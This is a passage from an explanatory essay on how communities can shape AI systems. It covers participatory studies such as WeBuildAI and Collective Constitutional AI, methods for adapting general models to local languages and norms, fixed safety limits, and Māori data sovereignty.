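score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

Each x is a fact about the organisation, rescaled from 0 to 1, and each β is the weight the participant seems to give it. Suppose someone's weight for poverty is 2 and her weight for travel time is −1. An organisation with a poverty value of 0.8 and a travel value of 0.5 scores 1.1. A closer one in a richer area, with values of 0.3 and 0.1, scores 0.5, so her model ranks it lower.

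Participants could also write their own scoring rule by assigning points to each factor. The researchers then showed them this rule and the model learned from their answers, without saying which was which, and went through the cases where the two disagreed. Of the 15 people who got this far, ten chose the learned model and five chose their written rule. *WeBuildAI* describes one participant, the director of a shelter and food pantry, who kept his written rule even though it predicted only 76 percent of his answers to new questions, compared with 90 percent for the learned model. He thought that policy should come from principles and didn't trust his case-by-case choices.

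A staff member at the charity had the opposite reaction. Her written rule favoured poor areas, but her answers about particular cases favoured short drives, because the cases reminded her of real deliveries. She found the written rule appealing but chose the model based on her answers, since travel time mattered most in practice. One person can therefore have the same conflict between what they do and what they endorse that a community can, and she could resolve hers once she saw both models.

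To combine the participants' models, the project used the Borda rule. Each model ranks all the organisations that could take a donation. If there are *m* of them, the one in position *k* gets *m* − *k* points, and the organisation with the most points comes first. Nearly all the participants thought that some groups should have more influence than others. On average, they gave 46 percent of the votes to the charity's staff, 24 percent to recipient organisations, 19 percent to volunteers and 11 percent to donors. Here is an invented example with three possible recipients, in which everyone within a group agrees:

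| Group | Votes | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | Pantry | School | Shelter |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | Shelter | School | Pantry |
| Volunteers | 19 | Shelter | School | Pantry |
| Donors | 11 | School | Pantry | Shelter |

A first choice is worth 2 points per vote and a second choice 1, so the school gets 111 points, the pantry 103 and the shelter 86. The school wins although only the donors, the least influential group, put it first. Similarly, in the real system, the top twelve recommendations often included no group's first choice. Such a compromise is sensible for food, since another donation will arrive in an hour, but it would be less useful for deciding whether to release a voice model, where there may be no acceptable middle option.

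The three staff members had about 15 votes each, while each person from a recipient organisation had three. Participants from the other groups supported giving staff the most influence, because staff see the whole operation. The people who eat the food had no votes. Lee and colleagues explain that the charity had no contact details for them, that they generally knew nothing about how food rescue works, and that the staff who serve them could represent their interests. These reasons are understandable for a first trial, but the trial still left out the people with the most at stake.

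The researchers tested the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. The Gini index is 0 when every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 when one gets them all. It fell from 68 under the dispatchers to 42 under the algorithm. The median poverty rate in the areas that received food rose from 18.3 to 21.6 percent, and the median distance fell from 6.15 to 5.5 miles.

The more even distribution is weak evidence for the value of participation, because choosing organisations at random produced a still lower index of 32. The algorithm also sent more food to poor areas without lengthening drives, which is better evidence because random choice would not favour poor areas. But the study didn't compare the algorithm with a formula written by the staff alone, which might have done equally well.

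Participation changed what people knew about one another. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared mainly about short drives, but learned that many didn't. One volunteer trusted the charity less after learning that staff gave little weight to poverty and food access, but she still considered the algorithm fair because everyone had helped to build it. Dispatchers kept the final decision on each donation, as almost all participants wanted.

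### Principles that most people accept

A community can write principles for a language model, because a good answer to a frightened woman's question can't be reduced to a few numbers the way a ranking of food pantries can. In constitutional AI, a method developed at the AI company Anthropic, a model takes over from people in judging many of the preference pairs. It picks the answer in each pair that better fits a principle such as "choose the response that is most respectful". The list of principles is called a constitution. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this as more transparent than training on the opaque choices of paid crowdworkers, because the public can read the principles and argue about them.

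In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project let members of the public write the list. They recruited 1,002 American adults who had heard of generative AI and were representative of the population by age, gender, income and region. On the website Polis, participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and could add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with. Participants contributed 1,127 more, and 275 remained after the team removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and statements it considered irrelevant.

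Polis sorts voters into groups with similar voting records, and here it found two. The researchers ranked each statement by its group-aware consensus:

GAC = (share of group A who agree) × (share of group B who agree)

Multiplying the shares excludes any statement that either group strongly opposes. If everyone in A and half of B agree, the score is only 0.5, even if A is much larger. The final cutoff was 0.723, so a statement with 90 percent support in one group and 80 percent in the other would have just missed it, at 0.72. The team set the cutoff to match the length of Anthropic's existing constitution, rather than by deciding how much agreement a principle ought to have. It counted 95 separate ideas in that constitution and accepted public statements until it had the same number, partly to reduce the risk that training would fail.

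*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that this is still a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the groups' approval rates protects a minority that forms one of the voting groups, but not a smaller one spread across both. Suppose 5 percent of each group are deaf, and they all reject a statement that everyone else accepts. The statement still scores 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and becomes a principle. A village using this method would need another way to notice when everyone who opposes a statement belongs to the same subgroup, such as women under twenty.

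Three researchers merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions. The team then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from Anthropic. About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public's stressed objectivity and access for people with disabilities more. The models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and human raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. On a test of whether models rely on stereotypes when a question leaves out important details, the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories, including disability.

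The public's model represented Americans' political opinions less closely than the model with Anthropic's principles, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every group from very liberal to very conservative. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion, in line with the public's demand for impartiality. On questions of evidence, such as whether the moon landing was faked, it answered more readily than the other model. A community may well want an AI system that doesn't share its members' opinions. The public's model would have scored lower on a test of how closely models match a population's opinions because it did what the public asked.

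Participants mostly agreed with one another, and Huang and colleagues suggest that such exercises could transcend partisan divides. But they probably agreed partly because the statements were so general. A strict congregation and its critics can accept that an AI system should be respectful and still disagree about whether it should tell a fifteen-year-old's parents what she asked. Lee and colleagues observe that people who share moral principles tend to disagree once someone has to turn those principles into thresholds and trade-offs.

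The constitution also didn't specify what to do when principles conflict, so the model had to decide. The study didn't directly measure whether the model followed each principle, and *C3AI* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work that nobody had yet investigated this. A committee that uses the method should therefore check whether the adviser's answers follow its list of principles.

### Judging concrete answers

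Huang and colleagues recommend that future projects show participants how a model behaves and let them talk to one another. A team at Google DeepMind made such discussion central to its method. In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) held a series of discussions about language model outputs with four historically underrepresented groups in the United States. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) describes these as deliberative focus groups that defined rules for a chatbot's behaviour. Bergman and colleagues conclude that such discussions are valuable for drawing out "latent normative perspectives", views about what is right that people hold but may not have put into words.

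In a discussion, people can explain why an answer bothers them, which they can't do by voting on a finished statement. But the discussion depends heavily on the material the researchers provide. According to *CALMA* (2025), the STELA researchers chose the sample dialogues and set the themes in advance. *CALMA* distinguishes between choosing which values matter and choosing a position on them. For example, people who discuss a researcher's examples of offensive language can say exactly where they would draw the line, but they may never get to say that they worry about the chatbot keeping a record of their questions.

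A project at a Nordic online encyclopedia shows how a group can turn examples into rules. *Editorial Alignment* (Enni, Bilstrup and colleagues, 2026) describes work with senior editors on a chatbot that uses the encyclopedia's articles to answer questions. A first workshop in late 2025 produced general wishes, such as a tone better suited to young readers, but nobody could describe that tone in terms a developer could use.

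Before a second workshop in spring 2026, four editors each chose three of the chatbot's real answers and edited them as they would edit an article. They presented their edits to the group, which used these to list values and rules and tried to resolve the contradictions. In one answer, to a question about train times, the chatbot gave the history and geography of the stations before saying that it couldn't help. The editors wanted the conclusion first. Another answer, about a form of neurodivergence, was accurate but left out context that would have countered a common prejudice, and the editors agreed that it should be longer.

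The researchers then showed the group four answers written to provoke them, including one aimed at schoolchildren and one full of emojis. The editors now had to justify every change by a rule on the list, or amend the list if no rule supported the change. They objected strongly to answers that addressed the reader as "you" or guessed what the reader knew. These objections had not come up when they discussed tone in general, even though the first workshop had covered style.

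The group finished with five values, such as "do not talk down to the reader," and twelve rules for putting them into practice, such as "avoid making assumptions about the reader." The developers adapted the chatbot mainly by changing its instructions and constraining the format of its answers, which now open with an impersonal summary. The paper doesn't test how reliably the chatbot follows the rules or whether readers like the result.

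This procedure would suit the clinic committee. Its members could each rewrite a few of the adviser's answers and find out where they disagree. For example, they might all accept the rule "encourage early visits" until they read an answer in which the adviser reminds a woman for the third time after she has said no. If they disagreed about whether this was persistence or nagging, they could then agree on a limit of one reminder. Votes and formulas could still help with other choices, such as how to weigh distance against weeks of pregnancy when appointments run short.

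Answers from real use, however, reflect only the people who already use the system. The committee would never see an answer to a woman who doesn't own a phone. Someone has to ask her what she would have wanted, and the committee can then use invented cases to discuss her situation. The editors' project had a similar gap because no readers took part. The editors preferred a formal tone even if it lost them some readers, while the encyclopedia's managers put at least as much weight on reaching young and less educated people.

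### Influence without power

These exercises give developers data that would otherwise be expensive to collect, and let them say that the community helped design the product. Critics argue that participants often get little in return. Enni and colleagues cite *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) for the warning that participation in AI can shrink to data collection. In that case, developers combine people's answers statistically and use them to steer a model, but the people who gave the answers have no say in what happens next.

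Enni and colleagues apply this criticism to their own work. The editors influenced the chatbot's design: they argued with one another, wrote the rules and saw the chatbot change. But they had no power over the design, because the encyclopedia's management owned the project and could override or quietly ignore the rules without asking the editors.

To find out how much power a project gives its participants, a reader can ask who set the question, who can veto a decision and who can stop the system. The last column of this table follows from who controlled each system:

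| Project | Who set the question? | Who could veto a decision? | Who could stop the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food rescue | The charity and the researchers, drawing on earlier interviews | The dispatcher, for each donation | The charity |
| Public constitution | The researchers, though participants could add statements | The researchers, as moderators, or either voting group, by opposing a statement | Anthropic |
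| Encyclopedia chatbot | The project team, though editors chose which answers to discuss | Management | Management |

A fair procedure may matter little if it covers only a narrow question. The participants in the constitution project could propose nearly any rule for a chatbot, but nobody asked them whether the company should build one or what it should do with the profits. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left out decisions about how a developer is organised and governed, and that their work could do harm by distracting people from those decisions. Similarly, a clinic committee has little control over what matters if it can choose the adviser's tone but not whether the adviser reports late visits to an insurer.

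A reasonable test is whether some body that answers to the members has a veto it can use without the developer's permission. Not every participant needs one, because if any one family could block the adviser's target, the village might never have a target.

Participants may also have power outside the formal procedure, because a developer who depends on a community's continued cooperation is more likely to keep listening to it. The food charity needs its volunteers and donors, who can stop driving or send their food elsewhere if they hate the algorithm. The 1,002 Americans had nothing to withhold once they had voted. The people who eat the donated food could only refuse it, which would mostly hurt themselves.

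Some projects offer participants more than consultation. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes an allocation procedure in which participants decide, before the algorithm runs, how it should balance individual votes against shared values. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (June 2026) goes further technically by assembling AI systems from models that many people contribute. It argues that contributors have a legitimate claim on how the whole system is used, and suggests that their models could vote as they did in the food project. But it states that the researchers assembled and ran the systems themselves and set up no collective governance. It also raises the possibility of weighting decisions by contribution, which would favour people who can afford to train a model.

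One community exercised its power more clearly in 2026 by refusing a use of AI. In March, according to Enni and colleagues, the English-language Wikipedia community voted 44 to 2 to prohibit using language models to generate or rewrite articles, partly because volunteers would have to clean up the errors. Those volunteers made the rule themselves, and no company had to agree to it. Agreeing on a ban was also much simpler than designing a system, and the 46 voters were a tiny share of Wikipedia's editors, so it is unclear how well they represented the rest.

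DAIR, a research institute that works with communities AI usually doesn't serve, includes refusal among its aims, along with questioning and reshaping AI systems. It also treats participation as labour, and holds that community members should receive pay and recognition as researchers do. The food project paid its participants $10 an hour. Better pay would make it easier for poorer people to take part, but it would not give them any control over the result, because the developer could still ignore their advice.

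### When the community changes its mind

A goal that was right when a committee adopted it can become wrong within three years because the village has changed. It might have a second midwife, a new road, or a group of young mothers who find the adviser condescending. People also change their minds while working out what they want. In the food project, 13 participants chose to answer another 50 to 100 questions after writing their rules, so that their models would reflect their current views.

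Eight of the 23 participants dropped out early because their jobs or schedules changed, but their models still voted in the final test. This did no harm in a simulation, but in a working system, the model of a canteen manager who left her job years ago could still help decide who gets the food. Lee and colleagues considered letting people join at any time and update their models, but a community would also need a rule for when to stop counting an old model's votes.

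The simplest safeguard is to give each goal a review date. Enni and colleagues propose recurring workshops in which editors check recent answers to see whether the chatbot follows the rules and to find problems the rules don't cover. They also suggest treating the rules as something like a constitution, which nobody could override without a formal editorial process. At the village's review, the committee should ask whether the adviser is meeting its target and also whether the village still wants that target, since a rise in early visits would answer only the first question.

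The committee should also decide in advance what happens if it misses the date. If the target continues, a committee that has stopped meeting could go on directing the adviser for years. If it lapses, the adviser can still answer women's questions but no longer promotes early visits. A lapse could end a good programme because a few people were busy, so a month's warning and a short extension would be sensible. Still, lapsing seems safer overall, because the adviser then keeps pressing a goal on people only if the committee decides it should.

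Frequent reviews also have a drawback. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that repeated consultations without tangible results may cause participation fatigue. A community will probably benefit more from a yearly review that can change the adviser than from monthly surveys that have no effect on it.

Between reviews, the committee needs a record of disputes. Suppose a midwife complains that the adviser brought up early visits with a woman who had just described a miscarriage. The entry should include what the adviser said, which rule it was following, who objected, and what the committee decided and why. If the adviser broke a rule, the developer has to fix the adviser, but if it followed the rules exactly, the committee has to change them, as the editors did when they found an edit that nothing on their list justified. Repeated objections to the same rule would be a good reason to hold the next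 review early.

The record should include objections that failed, since the same complaint from five women over two years means more than a single complaint. People whose objections fail should also be able to find out how they were handled. In *Komitee Equal Shares*, each participant gets a receipt showing how the procedure used her voting budget, and a woman who complains about the adviser could get a similar reply. But in a small village, even an entry without a name may reveal who is pregnant. The committee may have to publish only the disputed rule and its decision, and leave the rest of the record with a trusted midwife.

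Members should be able to withdraw what they contributed, and how easy this is depends on the procedure. In the food project, each person had a separate model, so the charity could remove one from the vote without rebuilding the others. In the constitution project, each participant's votes were combined with others into percentages, and her statement may have become half a sentence in a principle that three researchers wrote. Removing her votes would probably change nothing, and removing her influence on the model would require retraining it. Organisers should explain how hard it is to withdraw a contribution before people take part.

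The community as a whole also needs a way to withdraw, and it may need a developer's help to do so if its target is in a fine-tuned model instead of a system prompt. A right to withdraw is of little use if the village can no longer manage without the system. If the clinic lets its receptionist go because the adviser books all the appointments, the committee will find it very hard to switch the adviser off, even if its agreement with the developer allows it. Keeping a paper appointment book and someone who knows how to use it would make withdrawal practical.

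## How far can a general-purpose model be adapted to one community?

A community that has set a target and rules for its AI system still needs a model that follows them. Very few communities can build one, so nearly all start with a company's general-purpose model and try to adapt it. The cheap methods leave most of the model unchanged, and the thorough ones cost more than most villages, congregations or forums can afford.

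Dennison, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts*, studied eight free systems that non-profit organisations run for farmers, patients, teachers, courts and others in seven countries. They interviewed 17 of the developers and subject experts behind these systems, but none of the people who use them. The sample is also skewed towards success, since it includes only projects that reached real users. Two of the four authors had helped to build three of the systems, though neither took part in the interviews.

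### Instructions and word lists

The easiest method is to write instructions in a system prompt, and most of the teams started there. Shiksha Copilot drafts lesson plans for teachers in India. For lessons on the vitamins and minerals in everyday dishes, its language model tended to give examples such as Caesar salad, which means little to a child in a rural school, so the developers added an instruction to use Indian examples.

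Instructions work less well for fine details such as local vocabulary. VetBot, which answers livestock farmers' questions, didn't recognise some local words used by farmers in Tamil Nadu, including several for "fever". Its developers added the words to the prompt, but they kept finding more and eventually asked farmers to use standard Tamil. FarmerChat is a better-funded farming assistant. Its developers compiled a glossary of words that Bhojpuri speakers use in place of Hindi ones, so that the software could substitute the Hindi words before passing a question to the model.

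A prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so the system will fall back on the base model's default behavior in any case the committee's rules don't cover. Whoever runs the system can easily undo a prompt. The company can also undo it by accident when it replaces the underlying model, because the new version may respond differently to the same instructions. The committee would need to retest the system with a fixed set of questions after every update.

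### A library to answer from

Five of the eight projects use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a library of documents for passages that resemble the user's question and adds them to the prompt so that the model can answer from them.

The documents a model searches can make its answers follow a policy as well as supply facts. In the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, where the government wants farmers to avoid chemicals, FarmerChat searches only the government's documents, not its general library. A farmer there who asks about a pest should get natural remedies from a language model that might recommend a pesticide elsewhere. This is close to what the clinic committee wants, but the goal here is the state government's, and Dennison and colleagues don't report whether the farmers share it.

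Mistakes in a library are easy to correct. ASHABot, which helps community health workers in India, couldn't answer questions about a new payment in Rajasthan for families with a baby girl until experts noticed that the scheme was missing from its library and added it. Whoever controls the library can delete any passage just as easily.

The software still has to find the right passage, and it can fail in a language it handles poorly. VetBot gave farmers treatments for goats when they asked about lambs, because the Tamil for "lamb" (*semmari aadu*) contains the word for "goat" (*aadu*). Several projects reduce such errors by keeping their libraries in English, so they have to translate local documents first. The translation might lose a midwife's indirect way of mentioning a pregnancy.

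Keeping the answers reliable also takes a lot of work. Teachers had to review about 800 of Shiksha Copilot's lesson plans for each of six grades, or 4,800 in every state, and must repeat the review whenever the curriculum changes. One of the experts interviewed thought this threatened the project's long-term survival.

### Changing the parameters

Prompts and libraries are of little use if the model can barely process the language. About 350,000 women in Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria use PROMPTS, a text-message service that answers questions about pregnancy and motherhood. Existing models hardly supported some of the languages it needed, such as Hausa, so its team trained a model further on text in those languages, and then on examples of instructions and answers. One developer said waiting a year for better commercial models could have left hundreds of thousands of mothers without answers. Commercial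 models later outperformed the team's Swahili model. The work may well have been worth doing, but a community that fine-tunes a model should expect to replace it before long.

Most of the effort goes into the data, about 80 percent of it by one FarmerChat developer's estimate. ReadAI, which assesses how well children read aloud, collected about 2,500 hours of speech from 180,000 children. The team first recorded with noise-cancelling microphones, but the resulting model performed poorly in the noisy places where children take the test, so the team had to redo its recordings.

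An adapter is a cheaper form of fine-tuning. The developer freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of new ones alongside them. In a common version called LoRA, a large table of numbers W in the model becomes

W + BA

where B and A are two narrow tables whose product has the same shape as W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 8 columns wide and A is 8 rows deep, they hold 65,536 between them, or 0.4 percent as many. A village could keep its adapter as a small file and remove its effects by switching it off. FarmerChat tried adapters and found that they preserved much of the gain in quality at lower cost, but they slowed the replies too much for farmers who expected a live conversation.

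Ordinary fine-tuning is harder to reverse, since a team can go back to an earlier copy only if it kept one. A company that hosts the model can also retire it. Both forms of fine-tuning keep most of what the model learned from its original training text.

Asking people to choose between pairs of answers seems to be a poor way to convey their values to a model. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, examined conversations about values and controversial subjects in which people had chosen between models' answers and explained why. Only 11.4 percent of the explanations mentioned agreement with the person's values, while 55.7 percent mentioned helpfulness and 29.5 percent factual accuracy. People didn't cite values steadily more often as the values expressed in the two answers diverged. A language model sorted the explanations, so the exact figures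 are uncertain, but the gap is large. If committee members choose between answers for the health adviser, they should also say which value each choice was based on. Otherwise the developers may produce a more fluent adviser that is no closer to the committee's aims.

### Small models that advise a large one

A community can also leave the large model alone and attach a small one of its own. Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, fine-tuned six copies of Mistral 7B on news and social media posts, mostly American, from the political left, centre and right. They called the results community models. When a user asks a question, each community model writes a comment. The large model then uses the comments in one of three ways, which correspond to the three kinds of pluralism in the *Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*:

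- For an Overton answer, it summarises all the comments.
- For a steerable answer, it picks the comment that best fits a stated group and writes its reply with that comment in view.
- For a distributional answer, it works out the probability of each possible answer once for every comment, and the software averages the results.

The average is weighted:

d = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ

Each *d* on the right is the set of probabilities that follows one community's comment, and the weights *w* add up to 1. Suppose the question is whether a woman who is eight weeks pregnant should come to the clinic now. The probability of "yes" is 0.9 after the village model's comment, 0.4 after a district model's and 0.3 after a national one's. If the weights are based on population and are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the combined probability of "yes" is 0.09 + 0.12 + 0.18, or 0.39. The adviser would tell most women to wait,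 even though the village had added its own model.

In one test, ChatGPT had to give the most common survey answer of a particular group of Americans. It did so 53.1 percent of the time on its own, 48.9 percent when prompted to reflect diverse values, and 56.4 percent with the community models attached. The community models helped more on a task about whether a given value supports or opposes an action, raising accuracy from 60 to 73 percent.

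Communities without a model in the pool may benefit little, or may even be represented less accurately. Feng and colleagues also measured the distance between models' answers and national surveys. For a version of Llama 2 13B without alignment training, adding the six community models cut the distance for the United States from 0.283 to 0.217 but raised it for Nigeria from 0.274 to 0.296. On average across the models tested, the distance for Nigeria did fall, but by less than for the other six countries examined. Adding one more model, for African culture, brought answers closer to surveys in Nigeria and Kenya, by 6.7 percent on average, without disturbing the results for unrelated countries. One model for a whole continent is a very crude way to represent a community, but the result suggests that developers can add a missing group to such a system without retraining the large model.

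The large model still writes the final answer. According to an automatic check, only about half of the community models' comments were reflected in that answer, and about a third of its sentences weren't based on any comment. Stronger large models reflected more of the comments but also added more material of their own. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) describes a simpler arrangement, in which the large model only chooses the most suitable community model and the system can return that model's answer unchanged. This preserves the community model's wording, but the answer no longer benefits from the large model's skill.

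A community that holds the only copy of its model can withdraw it from the larger system, but whoever runs that system sets the weights, writes the selection prompt and can remove any community's model.

### Starting from scratch

In *Pearl-Chat*, Kambale and Sankara (2026) built a model for Luganda, a language with more than 10 million speakers in East Africa, without starting from any company's model. Their clearest success is the tokeniser, the part of a language model that cuts text into pieces before processing it. Commercial tokenisers are trained mainly on English and other widely used languages, so they split Luganda into more pieces. On one ten-word sentence, Pearl-Chat's tokeniser produced 16 pieces, GPT-4o's 32 and Llama 3's 34. Services usually charge by the piece, so poor tokenisation can roughly double what a Luganda speaker pays. The cheaper methods of adapting an existing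 model normally leave its tokeniser unchanged.

In other respects Pearl-Chat is tiny, with about 8.5 million parameters. The community models that Feng and colleagues used each have roughly 800 times as many. Pearl-Chat can take in 256 pieces of text at once, or about 160 words of Luganda. It learned to converse from 510 dialogues about greetings, daily courtesies, geography and general knowledge.

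The model's reported scores are nearly perfect, including 0.98 out of 1 on a measure of how far its answers overlap with reference answers, but that test had only six questions. On six other dialogues, its perplexity was 1.20, meaning it was about as unsure of each next piece of text as if it were choosing between 1.2 equally likely options. Real conversation is less predictable than that, so these dialogues probably resemble the training ones closely. The team checked for dialogues shared between the two sets by comparing digital fingerprints, which match only exact copies, so the check could have missed near-copies.

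Building from scratch also doesn't guarantee that a model carries its community's values. Kambale and Sankara estimate that, counted in pieces of text, about half of the training text is a Luganda Bible and more than a third comes from pairs of Luganda and English sentences. This selection reflects what people had already translated and put online rather than a decision by Luganda speakers. However, the developers have published the parameters, so anyone can copy and change the model, and no company can take it away. A village could fully control such a model, though using it for health advice would be unsafe.

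### What decided how far the projects got

The choice of method was only a small part of the story in the eight deployed systems. Dennison and colleagues group what shaped them under six factors:

| Factor | Example |
|---|---|
| Language | FarmerChat works with speakers of Amharic and Oromo in Ethiopia, but most models don't support Oromo at all. |
| Institution | Teachers would not consider Shiksha Copilot's lesson plans unless they followed the format their state requires. |
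| Safety | A doctor reviews every message from CataractBot, which advises eye-surgery patients. |
| Task | ReadAI has to record children's reading mistakes, which ordinary speech recognition would correct. |
| End users' demography | PROMPTS uses text messages so that mothers with basic phones can afford it. |
| Domain | LegalTranslateAI, which translates court judgments, needs exact and consistent legal terms. |

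Institutional support seems to have most influenced how widely people used a system. PROMPTS signs agreements with county governments and appears under the county's name, so mothers treat it as a public service. FarmerChat advertised on Facebook, where many farmers assumed a free service must be a scam. VetBot relied on volunteers and struggled to spread. An AI adviser for a village might gain more trust from carrying the local clinic's name than from speaking the dialect better.

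The chatbots also needed a lot of human labour. For PROMPTS, people labelled about 100,000 messages to train a filter that sends urgent questions to a staffed help desk. ASHABot forwarded the questions it couldn't answer to local experts, but they were busy and often replied too late to help. A similar arrangement worked for CataractBot because the doctors already answered patients' questions on WhatsApp and the patients expected to wait.

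None of the methods adapted a model to the smallest communities. One expert called it "almost impossible" for a service as large as FarmerChat to keep up with words used only in a small area. Shiksha Copilot's team settled for dividing the state of Karnataka into three regions and letting teachers choose among examples from each. The teams also lacked the time and money to consider subtler harms, such as caste bias, which can persist even in a system that handles the local language well.

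### One model for millions of people

Most of these projects are built on a base model that their users had no part in shaping. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Gray and colleagues, 2024) argues that no company can fix this by consulting more people. It describes a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how far affected communities can shape a model meant for almost every use. People give good guidance about a particular system in a particular place, but a base model has no definite use or place. The companies that build such models are also not accountable to any one community.

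*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than a billion people use standalone AI systems each month. If they all belonged to communities of 1,000, and a company spent one hour consulting each community, it would need about a million hours, or five years of work for a hundred full-time staff. The communities' answers would also conflict, so a single set of defaults couldn't follow them all.

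Suresh and colleagues propose adding a shared layer, the "subfloor", between the base model (the "foundation") and the finished application (the "surface"). The subfloor is a set of tools, norms and rules for one field, such as reproductive health. The surface might be a chatbot that answers patients' questions about fertility. Communities would have a say in the subfloor and the surface, where they can discuss specific uses and harms.

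A shared layer would suit the village well. The village could never label 100,000 messages to build its own emergency filter, but several districts could share one, along with a library of checked medical facts and rules on privacy. The clinic committee would then set only its own target, its modesty norms and the adviser's manner. Ministries and large hospitals have the staff to run the shared layer, but the village might have as little influence over them as over the company. The company could still change or withdraw the base model.

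### Rules that communities can't change

Developers let the organisations that deploy their models change a good deal. The eight projects chose their systems' tone and sources and added their own refusals. But developers also train models to refuse some requests and add filters, and a customer's prompt is not supposed to turn off either safeguard. Laukkonen and colleagues, some of whom work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, list the usual categories of harm, which include help with weapons, violence and cyberattacks; illegal content such as child sexual abuse material; discrimination; misinformation; and manipulation.

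Some restrictions on a general-purpose model depend on culture much more than others. A ban on nerve gas conflicts with hardly any community's traditions, but a strict congregation and its neighbours may sincerely disagree about what counts as "unfair treatment".

The main practical reason for fixed limits is that anyone can write "in our community this is normal" in a prompt, and the company usually can't check whether that is true or whether the community agreed. A limit that such a claim could override would protect nobody. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that hateful groups could train community models too. Fixed limits also help small projects, which seldom have the resources to build their own, and offer some protection to community members who had no part in writing the prompt.

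Critics of fixed limits can object that companies set them without asking most of the people affected. Laukkonen and colleagues contrast "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to help them live up to their own higher aims, with "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else sets the aims. Broad limits can also block legitimate local uses. A hunting community might want an assistant to explain how to kill a seal quickly, but a violence filter could block the answer.

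A single worldwide list of limits will also miss local dangers. ASHABot refuses requests to reveal a baby's sex before birth because doing so is illegal in India, though parents in many other countries routinely ask. One developer also told Dennison and colleagues that models' protections can break down in languages they weren't trained in, especially when people speak of suicide in metaphors. The protections may therefore be weakest for the communities with the least say in setting them.

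The case for fixed limits is very strong for a short list of grave harms, particularly those that fall on people outside the community. It is much weaker for questions of manners, family duty or frankness. On these questions, a company could reasonably let a body accountable to the community change the defaults, as long as the company publishes which rules it will not change. A company can reliably enforce its rules only on models it hosts, because a group with its own copy of a model can retrain it.

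Laukkonen and colleagues want both individual users and communities to decide what a system should pursue, but the two can disagree. The committee's consent to an adviser that encourages early visits does not mean that each woman who uses it has consented.

### A guess about the person asking

However well developers adapt a model to a community, some members won't fit the description. Yao and colleagues suggest treating what is known about a community as a "revisable prior", a starting guess that is useful when the system has little information about a user. This guess should not override the values the user expresses or replace attention to her situation.

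The idea comes from probability theory. Suppose 80 percent of women in the district prefer indirect talk about pregnancy, so the adviser starts indirectly with a new user. She writes, "I'm pregnant, when should I come in?" If 60 percent of women who like plain talk would write this way, and only 5 percent of the others would, the chance that she prefers plain talk rises from 20 to 75 percent:

(0.20 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 0.75

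The adviser should now speak plainly. A system that applied the community's norm as a fixed rule would go on hinting.

The researchers' own data suggest that such guesses should start out weak. Their dataset, Re³Culture, contains answers from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. On a standard values questionnaire, demographic groups within a culture differed from one another almost as much as the cultures did (0.306 against 0.354 on the paper's measure). Even a person's own questionnaire answers correctly predicted which of two values she would put first in a concrete situation only about 53 percent of the time, when chance would give 50. Participants' priorities also changed with the subject. They gave more weight to conformity than to self-direction on questions of law and rights, but much less weight to conformity than to self-direction on choices about their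 own lives.

Yao and colleagues asked participants about their personal values and, separately, about what they thought their community expected. When language models played members of the participants' cultures, their answers were usually closer to the perceived expectations than to the personal values, and closer to the answers of adults under 45 than to those of older adults. A developer who tells a model to act for "women of this district" may therefore get a model that reflects what people think the district expects more than what the women value. A survey of the women would be a better source, provided it included those who are older or less visible.

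Re³Culture is limited by treating countries as communities. It may also exaggerate cultural differences, because participants answered only questions on which they thought their culture differed from others. Its main experiments don't test a system that revises its guesses during a conversation.

A user's words should affect a committee's target differently from a guess about that user. If a woman tells the adviser that she will wait until the fifth month for a visit, it should accept her decision but keep the target of early visits for the next woman who writes.

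## Who should own and control a community's AI system and its data?

When a community adapts a company's model, the company can usually still change or withdraw it. The community may also have handed over recordings of its members to get the system built. Many Indigenous people object to such arrangements because of how others have used data about them. In New Zealand, according to MIT Technology Review's *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people*, the British used early censuses of Māori tribes to track how well the policy of assimilating them was working. These critics instead propose data sovereignty, a people's authority over how anyone collects, holds and uses data about them or made by them.

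### A radio station that built its own speech recognition

Te Hiku Media is a Māori broadcaster in Kaitaia, a poor rural town in the far north of New Zealand. According to *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (Te Hiku Media, 2022), it opened in 1990 and belongs collectively to five *iwi*, or tribes. It aims to revive te reo Māori, the Māori language. From 1867, the law required schools to teach Māori children only in English, and some schools beat pupils who spoke te reo. After many Māori moved to the cities in the twentieth century, the share who spoke te reo fell from 90 to 12 percent within a generation.

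In May 2013, elders and other native speakers met and passed two resolutions that committed the station to digital work. They also confirmed its mission of spreading the kind of Māori spoken in the Far North. Few AI projects have an endorsed goal this clear.

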